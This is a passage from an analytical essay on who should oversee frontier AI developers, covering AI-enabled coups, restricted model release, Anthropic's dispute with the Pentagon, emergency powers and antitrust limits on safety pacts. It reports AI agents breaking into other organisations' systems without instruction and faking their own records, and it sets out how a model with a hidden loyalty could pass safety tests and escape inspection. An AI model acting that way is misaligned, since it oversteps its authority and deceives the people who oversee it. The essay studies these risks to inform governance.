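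The best evidence in Hao's book, which draws on about 300 interviews, concerns people who had no say in what the companies did. Workers in Kenya earned about $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, some of them written by AI, so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, was expected to review 15,000 items a month. The work changed him so much that his wife left with his stepdaughter. By Hao's account, OpenAI replied that the work was necessary for its mission to benefit humanity.

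In Chile, residents fought Google's plan to cool a data centre with water from one of the country's few public sources during a severe drought. They had to attract attention at Google's headquarters in California because dealing with its local office wasn't enough. These harms don't depend on whether AGI is possible.

Hao's closest historical comparison is with the British East India Company. It began by trading in India, turned its economic influence into political influence, and eventually did as it liked, with the backing of the British Crown. She sees a similar alliance forming between the American government and AI companies, with each using the other to extend its reach.

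The comparison is imperfect because the East India Company, unlike OpenAI, had its own army and collected taxes. An American company also depends on American courts, electricity and police in a way that a trading company several months' sail from London did not. But the Company's history is a problem for people who want governments to take over AI development. After Britain took direct control of India in 1858, Indians still could not vote out their rulers. Transferring an AI project from a company to the state, as Aschenbrenner expected, would likewise not make it accountable to everyone it affected.

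### Power through ownership and use

The AI Now Institute focuses more on what companies own than on what founders believe. Companies with the most chips, data, money and skilled staff have an advantage in modern AI, and the largest technology companies already had these. Newcomers seemed likely to challenge them in 2023, but OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The institute therefore thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not only whether ChatGPT is useful.

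It also describes a kind of power that has little to do with building frontier models. Banks, employers, police forces and immigration authorities use automated systems to make decisions about people, who may not know that software was used and may have no way to contest the decision. A bad system can be as oppressive as a good one, since people can lose their jobs because of its mistakes.

*Artificial Power* is less convincing about money. In 2025 it called the industry a bubble and saw no profitable uses for AI, current or foreseeable. Investors have since valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. They may be wrong, but the company can spend their money in the meantime, so a bubble doesn't protect against concentrated power. The institute is right that the belief in ever-bigger models benefits big companies, but it acknowledges that bigger models did perform better.

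### Corporation X

Acemoglu's argument works even if a developer solves the alignment problem. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2040. In 2039, AI will already be extremely capable, but people will still control it. Acemoglu calls whoever is in charge Corporation X. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, its AI would help, and the threat that people expect from AGI would arrive a year early. Guardrails against malicious users wouldn't prevent this, because the company could still use its own technology however it wanted.

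Even without malice, Corporation X might enrich its shareholders until inequality became so great that democracy stopped working properly. Acemoglu doubts that a second company would help, because competition could make both more ruthless. He wants much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and stronger democratic action to keep the governments that control AI accountable.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the hard part is making sure a careful developer reaches AGI first. But Acemoglu shows only that alignment is not enough, and he goes too far when he suggests that safety research is aimed at the wrong target. His view that human misuse will come before uncontrolled AI also looks doubtful now. He said that if AI began to act for itself before AGI, that day should count as the turning point. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026,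 so by that standard the day may already have come, and people now have to worry about both dangers at once.

He also moves quickly from having the best AI to being able to enslave people. A company may own the best model and still have to obey a judge, because the judge, unlike the company, can send the police. Anyone who claims that AI could change this has to explain how.

### How AI could make a coup easier

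The fullest explanation comes from people who also fear advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could safely get through the arrival of such systems. They start from the fact that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse, warn somebody or work badly on purpose.

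A plot is harder to keep secret when it needs many people. Suppose a hypothetical plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 90%.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for other people's help.

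**AI that is loyal to one leader.** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems, at first for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed. The systems obey the person at the top and have no separate loyalty to the law. Later that person gives an illegal order, and too few people remain in the chain of command to refuse it. Aschenbrenner thought that generals who could reject unlawful orders were a reason to trust a government project, but that safeguard would disappear in this scenario.

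Someone inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve them secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. Suppose the model passed its safety tests and the army and government adopted it. If it also helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. When the time came, systems across the government would act for the plotter. Customers could not discover the loyalty by using the model, and even expert inspectors might miss it, especially if the model faked its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

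Exclusive access means that a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. They could put huge numbers of copies to work on gaining power while everyone else still used weaker models. A lead of a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself quickly. This advantage begins before any product goes on sale, because developers use their best models internally first.

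A careful developer might reply that it will train its models to refuse to help with a coup, which Davidson and his colleagues also recommend. This training would be a real obstacle to a customer or a president, but much less of one to the company, which could train the refusal out. So they also want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, several groups to share access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

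If the critics are right, the strong form of the argument for latitude undermines its own aim, because removing external oversight to prevent a catastrophe would make one kind of catastrophe easier to bring about. The weak form is still defensible, since someone could accept audits for hidden loyalties and still object to an agency that took a year to approve every model.

The case is still largely theoretical, since nobody has staged such a coup and armies would have to hand over far more work to AI before one became possible. Some kinds of oversight could also increase the risk. A president with privileged access to every company's best model would be in a better position to seize power than any single chief executive, so it matters whether the inspectors answer to one person or also to courts and a legislature.

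### Howard's case against keeping models to a few

Restricted release means giving only selected users access to a model or its most dangerous abilities. It is the hardest case for both sides, because a company that keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists also creates the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI, saw the problem early. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues against proposals to license the development of powerful models. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can build in a way that rules out every harmful use. He concludes that the only way to guarantee people won't misuse such a model is to stop them from using it directly and offer them a limited service such as ChatGPT instead.

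But the people inside the company would still have the full model. They could study and modify its weights, retrain it for new purposes and use it to build better models, so their advantage would grow. Ambitious people would then try to steal the model, train their own, or gain positions of power at the companies and government departments that control access. A licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard feared an imbalance of power so severe that it could destroy society.

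He preferred to let many people have powerful models because he thought that most people are not malicious and that defenders would benefit from the models too. He wanted the law to regulate dangerous uses and secure dangerous equipment. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a pathogen, for example, securing all the printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. He also wanted companies to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure.

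Three years later, Howard looks right about insiders' advantage, but his claim that control is impossible looks weaker. He estimated that training a powerful model cost about $100 million, which any company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford, and he thought that gamers might pool their computers to do it. Frontier developers now spend billions, which makes it easier for a government to control who builds such models but also harder for anyone else to catch up with those developers.

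Howard also wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. However, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing. Howard could say that connecting a model to software tools counts as using it, even inside the company. A law on use would then have to cover much of what developers do before release, making it much more like the regulation he opposed.

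### The reply that wide release arms attackers

Howard's opponents usually reply that very few malicious people are needed to do enormous harm, and that a company can't take back weights it has published. Howard answers that controls fail anyway, because spies and criminals will steal the weights.

The two arguments can be compared using invented numbers. Suppose 10 million people would use an unrestricted model, and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, would attempt a serious attack. If the company gave the model to only 1,000 people with the same proportion of attackers, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01. Wide release would be safer only if defenders with the model could make each attack about 10,000 times less likely to succeed.

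Suppose Howard is right about theft, and one group of criminals is certain to steal the restricted model. Restriction would then leave about one attacker, compared with 100 under wide release, so wide release would be safer if it made each attack about 100 times less likely to succeed. Theft therefore makes Howard's case much stronger, but defenders would still have to gain a great deal from having the model. The calculation also leaves out his main concern, that the company itself will abuse its position.

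Whether defenders can gain that much depends on the danger. Howard is more persuasive about cyber abilities than about biological ones, because defenders can patch software but have no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to disease. The July attack also supports him on software, because Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse it.

For software, one compromise is to give defenders a model some weeks before everyone else, so that they can repair the worst flaws first. A short head start creates much less lasting power than permanent exclusive access, provided that wider access follows.

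### Who received Mythos and Astra's cyber abilities

Anthropic used this reasoning in the spring of 2026 when it gave its first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. In September, OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

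In both cases the developer made the choice. The rule was roughly that access should go to people who would use it for defence, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the company's judgment. A large software company is an obvious candidate because a flaw in its products affects millions of people, but it is less clear whether a hospital, a small open-source project or the government of a poor country should come next. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to justify its list or gives those left out a right of appeal.

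Howard would point out that Anthropic and OpenAI also chose themselves to receive access, since their employees had the models before any outsider did. The companies could produce the imbalance he feared by withholding their products, even without a licensing board.

If Mythos could find serious flaws faster than people could repair them, immediate wide release would have been reckless. That risk was a reason to limit the number of users, but not for the company to choose them alone. An independent body could have applied published criteria, heard complaints and checked how insiders were using the model, without giving any more attackers access to it.

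Control over access also gives a company influence with governments. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of his CNBC interviews. His department had already officially declared the company that made Mythos a danger to national security.

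### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in January 2026 for unrestricted use of its models for all lawful purposes, according to the radio station WFMD. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic was not hostile to the armed forces. It had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought that mass domestic surveillance would undermine democratic values, and that AI could not safely be used for some purposes.

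President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

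Anthropic was acting as a check on the state here, and on an important matter. A government that can watch everybody and command weapons that need no soldiers needs its citizens' cooperation much less. These are close to the conditions that Davidson and his colleagues fear. Anthropic also says the designation it received for refusing has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that its concern about AI is only a way to make money, although the refusal also won it a good deal of praise.

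On the other hand, nobody elected Amodei. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not a chief executive who wrongly withholds a tool that soldiers need. The Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, said Sean Parnell, its spokesman, Common Dreams reports. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

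Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the most careful version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the armed forces a vital system while keeping control over which lawful uses they may make of it.

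Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, accepting Anthropic's conditions would have restricted it little, at least for the moment, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide. But "all lawful purposes" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because technology may make a new kind of surveillance possible before Congress forbids it, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful.

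The two sides disagree about what Anthropic had refused. In November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, a much longer list than Amodei's. Anthropic is easier to defend if it forbade only two extreme uses than if it sold to an army and then objected to weapons.

Anthropic's refusal gave it more power if the Pentagon could not buy a similar model elsewhere. When several companies sell good models, a supplier that refuses is like a doctor who won't perform an operation that other doctors will. But if only one company has a good enough model, it can veto government policy by refusing. The same refusal would therefore be harder to justify from a company far ahead of its competitors, which is where proponents of latitude want the careful developer to be.

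### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation he had made under one of them. She accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). But she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She wrote of the administration's evidence, "The record is slim." She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

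On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

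The majority thought Anthropic could be a risk without being hostile. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its model for government users after delivery. The majority still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

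The judges had no evidence of a hidden loyalty, but they had a similar worry. Whoever trains a model may influence what it does when a customer uses it, and the customer can't easily find out. That is a legitimate concern for an army, but inspecting the model and having a second supplier would address it more directly than punishing a company for its stated conditions.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the petition. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it, and warned that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former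 National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared that developers would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The best-known signatories, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served Democratic presidents, though the group had served both parties.

On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the appeals court's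 ruling stands, and contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon risk breaking their contracts.

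## Emergency as a reason to suspend checks

When the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the majority mostly deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about the danger. People who want courts and legislatures to defer like this usually argue that a danger is so great and so near that normal controls must be suspended until it has passed. Presidents and generals have argued this way for centuries. A frontier developer that wants latitude to prevent a catastrophe makes the same argument for a company instead of a government.

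The size of a possible catastrophe is not enough to justify suspending a check on AI developers, because it can be used to support opposite demands. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as writing that even "the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives. On that reasoning, almost any measure that might lower the risk is justified. A developer could use it to demand freedom from inspectors, and Yudkowsky could use it to demand that governments shut the developer down. Anyone who wants to suspend a particular check therefore still has to show that people would be safer without it.

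### Deferring to the executive

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a well-known case for deference to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments constantly trade liberty against security. When a threat grows, extra security becomes more valuable, so a sensible government gives up some liberty to get it. They want the executive to decide how much, because it can act quickly and secretly and knows more about the threat than judges or legislators do.

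Posner and Vermeule accept that presidents make mistakes in a crisis, but they doubt that judges, who have less information, would correct more mistakes than they made. They also reject the common objection that emergency powers grow in every crisis and never shrink, pointing out that American governments have often given up wartime powers after the war.

The detention of Japanese Americans in the Second World War is a hard case for those who argue that judges should defer to the executive in an emergency because it knows more. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast, and in 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the army's judgment. A commission that Congress set up decades later blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Judges who defer for this reason also have to trust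 the executive to tell them what it knows, and in this case the government's lawyers kept from the court an intelligence report that undermined their case.

The case for deference is weaker still when the decision-maker is a company. A frontier developer can also move quickly and keep secrets, and it knows more about its models than any judge. But Posner and Vermeule's next book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), relies on elections and public opinion to restrain a president whom the law restrains only weakly, and nobody votes for the chief executive of OpenAI. A reader who accepted their whole argument could conclude that the president should have a free hand to regulate AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer seeking latitude wants.

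### Deciding before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, thinks urgency calls for procedures people have agreed on beforehand. One of her examples in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A person whose heart has stopped may die within minutes, so a bystander has no time to devise a treatment. But doctors devised one long ago and taught it to the public, so the bystander can act at once without taking orders from anyone. Her other examples include communities in rural Canada whose members promise in advance to help one another, and the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war.

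In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Scarry applies the idea to nuclear weapons, which an American president can launch without anyone else's consent. Cremer and Kemp, who draw on her work, quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". Defenders of the arrangement point out that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. That doesn't explain why a president can also start a nuclear war alone, when there is time to consult Congress.

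Prepared procedures work best when emergencies resemble each other, as cardiac arrests do. Nobody can write full instructions for an unprecedented AI emergency, but people can settle in advance who must hear about it, who may order a shutdown and who decides when to restart. OpenAI lacked an adequate procedure of this kind in July 2026, when the staff repairing one security problem didn't know what their colleagues had noticed in May. Most decisions about frontier models also allow far more time than a missile warning does, since training a model takes months.

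### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks when a danger might justify extreme powers for governments. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

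His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

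Suppose anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't fear punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop all of them in advance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

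He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even a very accurate system could produce that ratio. If it caught all 8,000 plotters and mistook one innocent person in 10,000 for a plotter, it would lock up 800,000 innocent people.

In Bostrom's example, very few people who want to cause a global catastrophe are enough to cause one. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to, which is true but doesn't answer the example. A better objection is that the example is far from any known technology, and Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try something better. He told Cherwell, an Oxford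 student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

But he does say that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology. A government would then have to ask for the most extreme emergency powers in history before it could show anyone the emergency.

Bostrom's reasoning does little to support a developer's case for less oversight. If the world is vulnerable, governments have a strong reason to watch the companies whose research might produce the next dangerous technology.

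### The danger of the response

Cremer and Kemp reply that emergency powers can themselves lead to catastrophe. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to a crisis by reasserting their authority and hiding how they use it. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also argue that ordinary people seldom panic in disasters, but that elites, who receive the extra powers, sometimes do.

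The critics' strongest point against Bostrom's surveillance proposal is that the institutions most likely to create dangerous technologies (armed forces, powerful states and huge technology companies) often control the surveillance systems too. His proposal might restrain a lone terrorist while giving more power to the institutions that could do the most damage.

They also ask why he dismisses the simpler remedy of not building the dangerous technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a similar complaint about debates over AI, in which both enthusiasts and people who fear extinction often treat its development as inevitable. Cremer and Kemp's example of successful restraint is a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. This is a rather easy case for restraint, because no one expected to profit from controlling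 the weather as much as AI companies now expect to profit from AI.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate policies for reducing extreme risks before governments adopt them. They think citizens who would bear the risks are unlikely to accept reckless measures. But an elected government detained Japanese Americans, so independent courts are still needed alongside popular consent. An assembly would be far too slow to deal with a break-in by AI agents, but it could help write the rules that Scarry wants people to agree on beforehand.

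### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

Cremer and Kemp mention statistical evidence that natural disasters kill more people when an executive uses more emergency provisions. But in the best-known research on the question, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt measured the powers that constitutions allow, whether or not anyone used them.

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt examined disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the emergency powers it gives the executive, based on whether the executive can dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the press. They then compared these scores with the number of deaths, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income, type of government, region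 and year.

Countries that gave the executive more power had more deaths. By this estimate, a country with the highest possible score would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as a similar country with a score of zero (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 4). A more ordinary difference of one standard deviation would mean about 16% more deaths, so a flood that killed 100 people in one country would kill about 116 in the other. The power to suspend rights had the clearest link with deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

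Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as evidence that emergency powers do harm, because governments cannot choose when an earthquake strikes. However, the deaths could have another cause that is related to the kind of constitution a government chooses. For example, a country with a history of military rule might have both sweeping emergency powers and corrupt building inspectors, and the inspectors might be the cause of the deaths. The economists found no sign that countries facing more disasters wrote stronger powers into their constitutions, but they could not measure every other difference between countries.

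The link with deaths was also no stronger when a government had declared an emergency. If leaders did harm by using their special powers, the harm should appear mainly during declared emergencies, when they have those powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that leaders behave differently just because the powers are available. Unmeasured differences between countries would explain the result at least as well.

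Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on terrorism, which they summarize in *This time is different?* (2021), has a similar problem. Countries that declared an emergency after an attack suffered more attacks later, but governments may declare emergencies because they expect more attacks. The research therefore doesn't prove that emergency powers kill people, though it does count against the assumption that a leader with fewer constraints will save more lives, because if that were true, these countries should have had fewer deaths.

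### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the nearest precedent for giving a project vast resources with little oversight, and Aschenbrenner compared his proposed government AI project to it. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone would spend about that much on computing in a year at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

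President Roosevelt began the work with money he controlled, and the War Department later hid the cost in broad items of its budget. In February 1944, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives what the money was for, and they agreed to get it approved without explaining its purpose to other members. A few senators learned the secret that June.

Harry Truman nearly found out about the bomb in 1943, when he led a Senate committee investigating waste in war production. He asked about a huge plant in Washington State but stopped when Stimson asked him to. He became vice-president in January 1945 but learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt died in April. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941, so access to the secret did not depend only on a person's office.

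The Manhattan Project is probably the best historical evidence for the argument for giving AI developers freedom from oversight. The army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. A public debate would have revealed to Germany what the Americans were doing, and Congress might well have refused to pay for simultaneous work on several untried ways of making bomb fuel.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original justification had disappeared. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, yet carried on after Germany's defeat. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one. No outside body was responsible for checking whether the emergency that had justified the project's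 great expense and secrecy was over.

The secrecy also hid the project from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it. According to Bostrom, the Soviets would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb without those spies.

The secrecy around the bomb also hid medical experiments that contributed nothing to defeating Germany. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body processed it, almost all without informed consent.

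The scientists also had to judge for themselves whether their work might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right, but nobody independent of the project could check their calculation, even though everyone's life depended on it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

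After the war, the War Department supported a bill that would have preserved much of the secrecy and let military officers run a new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred control from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947. The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress informed.

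This supports the view that a democracy can recover control after an emergency, but the recovery was only partial. The Act kept atomic technology under government control and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The scientists who wanted international control of the bomb had little influence because, as Bostrom observes, they did not control nuclear policy. If a government took over an AI company, founders who expected to guide what they had built might have just as little influence.

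A 1954 law allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and left the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. A strict safety decision could damage the industry the commission was supposed to build. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of neglecting safety, and some of its own experts doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974, when it abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency. A government AI project that also checked its own models would combine the two jobs again.

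### Tests for an emergency exemption

An emergency exemption should pass three tests. Someone other than the beneficiary should declare the emergency, the exemption should expire, and someone independent should review how the beneficiary used it.

Ancient Rome followed the first two rules to some extent. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021), only the Senate could declare an emergency. The two consuls, who normally led the government, then appointed someone other than themselves as dictator for at most six months.

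The Serbian government got around the first test in 2020. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, it banned gatherings of more than 100 people because of COVID-19, then argued that parliament could not meet to confirm the state of emergency. OpenAI's option to relax its safety requirements when a rival acts recklessly fails the same test, because OpenAI itself decides when that has happened. A regulator could make that decision for the whole industry instead.

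Review need not delay an urgent decision. A developer could act first, keep complete records and explain itself to an investigator a few days later, as long as the investigator could impose a penalty. Such reviews are worthwhile because governments often break even their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about one in seven, were unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because some governments ignore a procedure they find too difficult. Requiring an extra approval is therefore a poor substitute for a later review.

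An emergency exemption should end when the emergency does, and that condition would be hardest to meet for advanced AI. Wars end and floods recede, but the danger from AI may grow with every new model. A developer that won the race could say it still needed the exemption to protect its lead. If a year passed without a catastrophe, it could claim that the exemption was working, and after a near miss, that it needed the exemption more than ever. Bostrom accepts that the world may remain vulnerable permanently if nobody finds a defence against a dangerous technology.

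An expiry date in the law is not enough if renewal is easy. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades because the law lets them do so each year without a vote in Congress. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but kept extending some of them until 2020. An exemption with a 95% chance of renewal each year will last 20 years on average.

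Bruce Ackerman, another American law professor, has proposed a remedy that Voigt calls a "supermajoritarian escalator". The longer an emergency lasts, the larger the parliamentary majority needed to extend it. Ackerman suggested 60% for the first extension, then 70%, then 80%. Under such a rule, a minority could end a developer's exemption while it was still useful, but the developer would then just return to normal oversight. If it needed different rules permanently, it could ask the legislature to pass them as ordinary law.

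Tying an exemption to a particular task, instead of to the danger from AI in general, would also help. For example, a regulator might let a developer share a model for 60 days, before the usual review, with people repairing a serious software flaw. After 60 days, the developer would have to stop or make a new case to the regulator, even though AI in general would still be dangerous. Antitrust relief could similarly cover one agreed slowdown.

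## Legal exemptions sought in the name of safety

In September 2026, Amodei asked that the American government let rival developers coordinate on safety without breaking competition law, which is close to an exemption for one agreed slowdown. Some developers have also wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws, and California's legislature considered shielding developers from some lawsuits if an approved third party had certified their models. All three exemptions would give developers more latitude, but only the antitrust exemption is meant to let them go slower.

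### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Any AI company may slow down by itself, but if it agrees with a competitor that both will, it risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the only two bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, they can charge more for each one, and they can't defend the agreement by arguing that people should eat less bread.

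Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. An agreement whose only purpose is to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers is illegal *per se*, so the judge does not consider whether it did any good. When a restriction is part of a genuine joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The rule of reason would probably apply to two labs that pay for joint safety research but set their own release dates, but it might not apply to two labs that promise each other to train more slowly.

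A safety defence is difficult even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the problem. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert thinks this ruling may stop courts from weighing public safety against harm to competition.

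Judges have some reason to be strict, because an honest safety pact and a profitable cartel can look the same from outside. If Anthropic and all its rivals cut their computing spending by a tenth, Anthropic would save almost $1 billion a quarter at its recent rate of spending, and it might lose no customers, because no rival would have pulled ahead.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They claim that the companies coordinated largely in public on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says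 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), though they don't deny that AI is dangerous.

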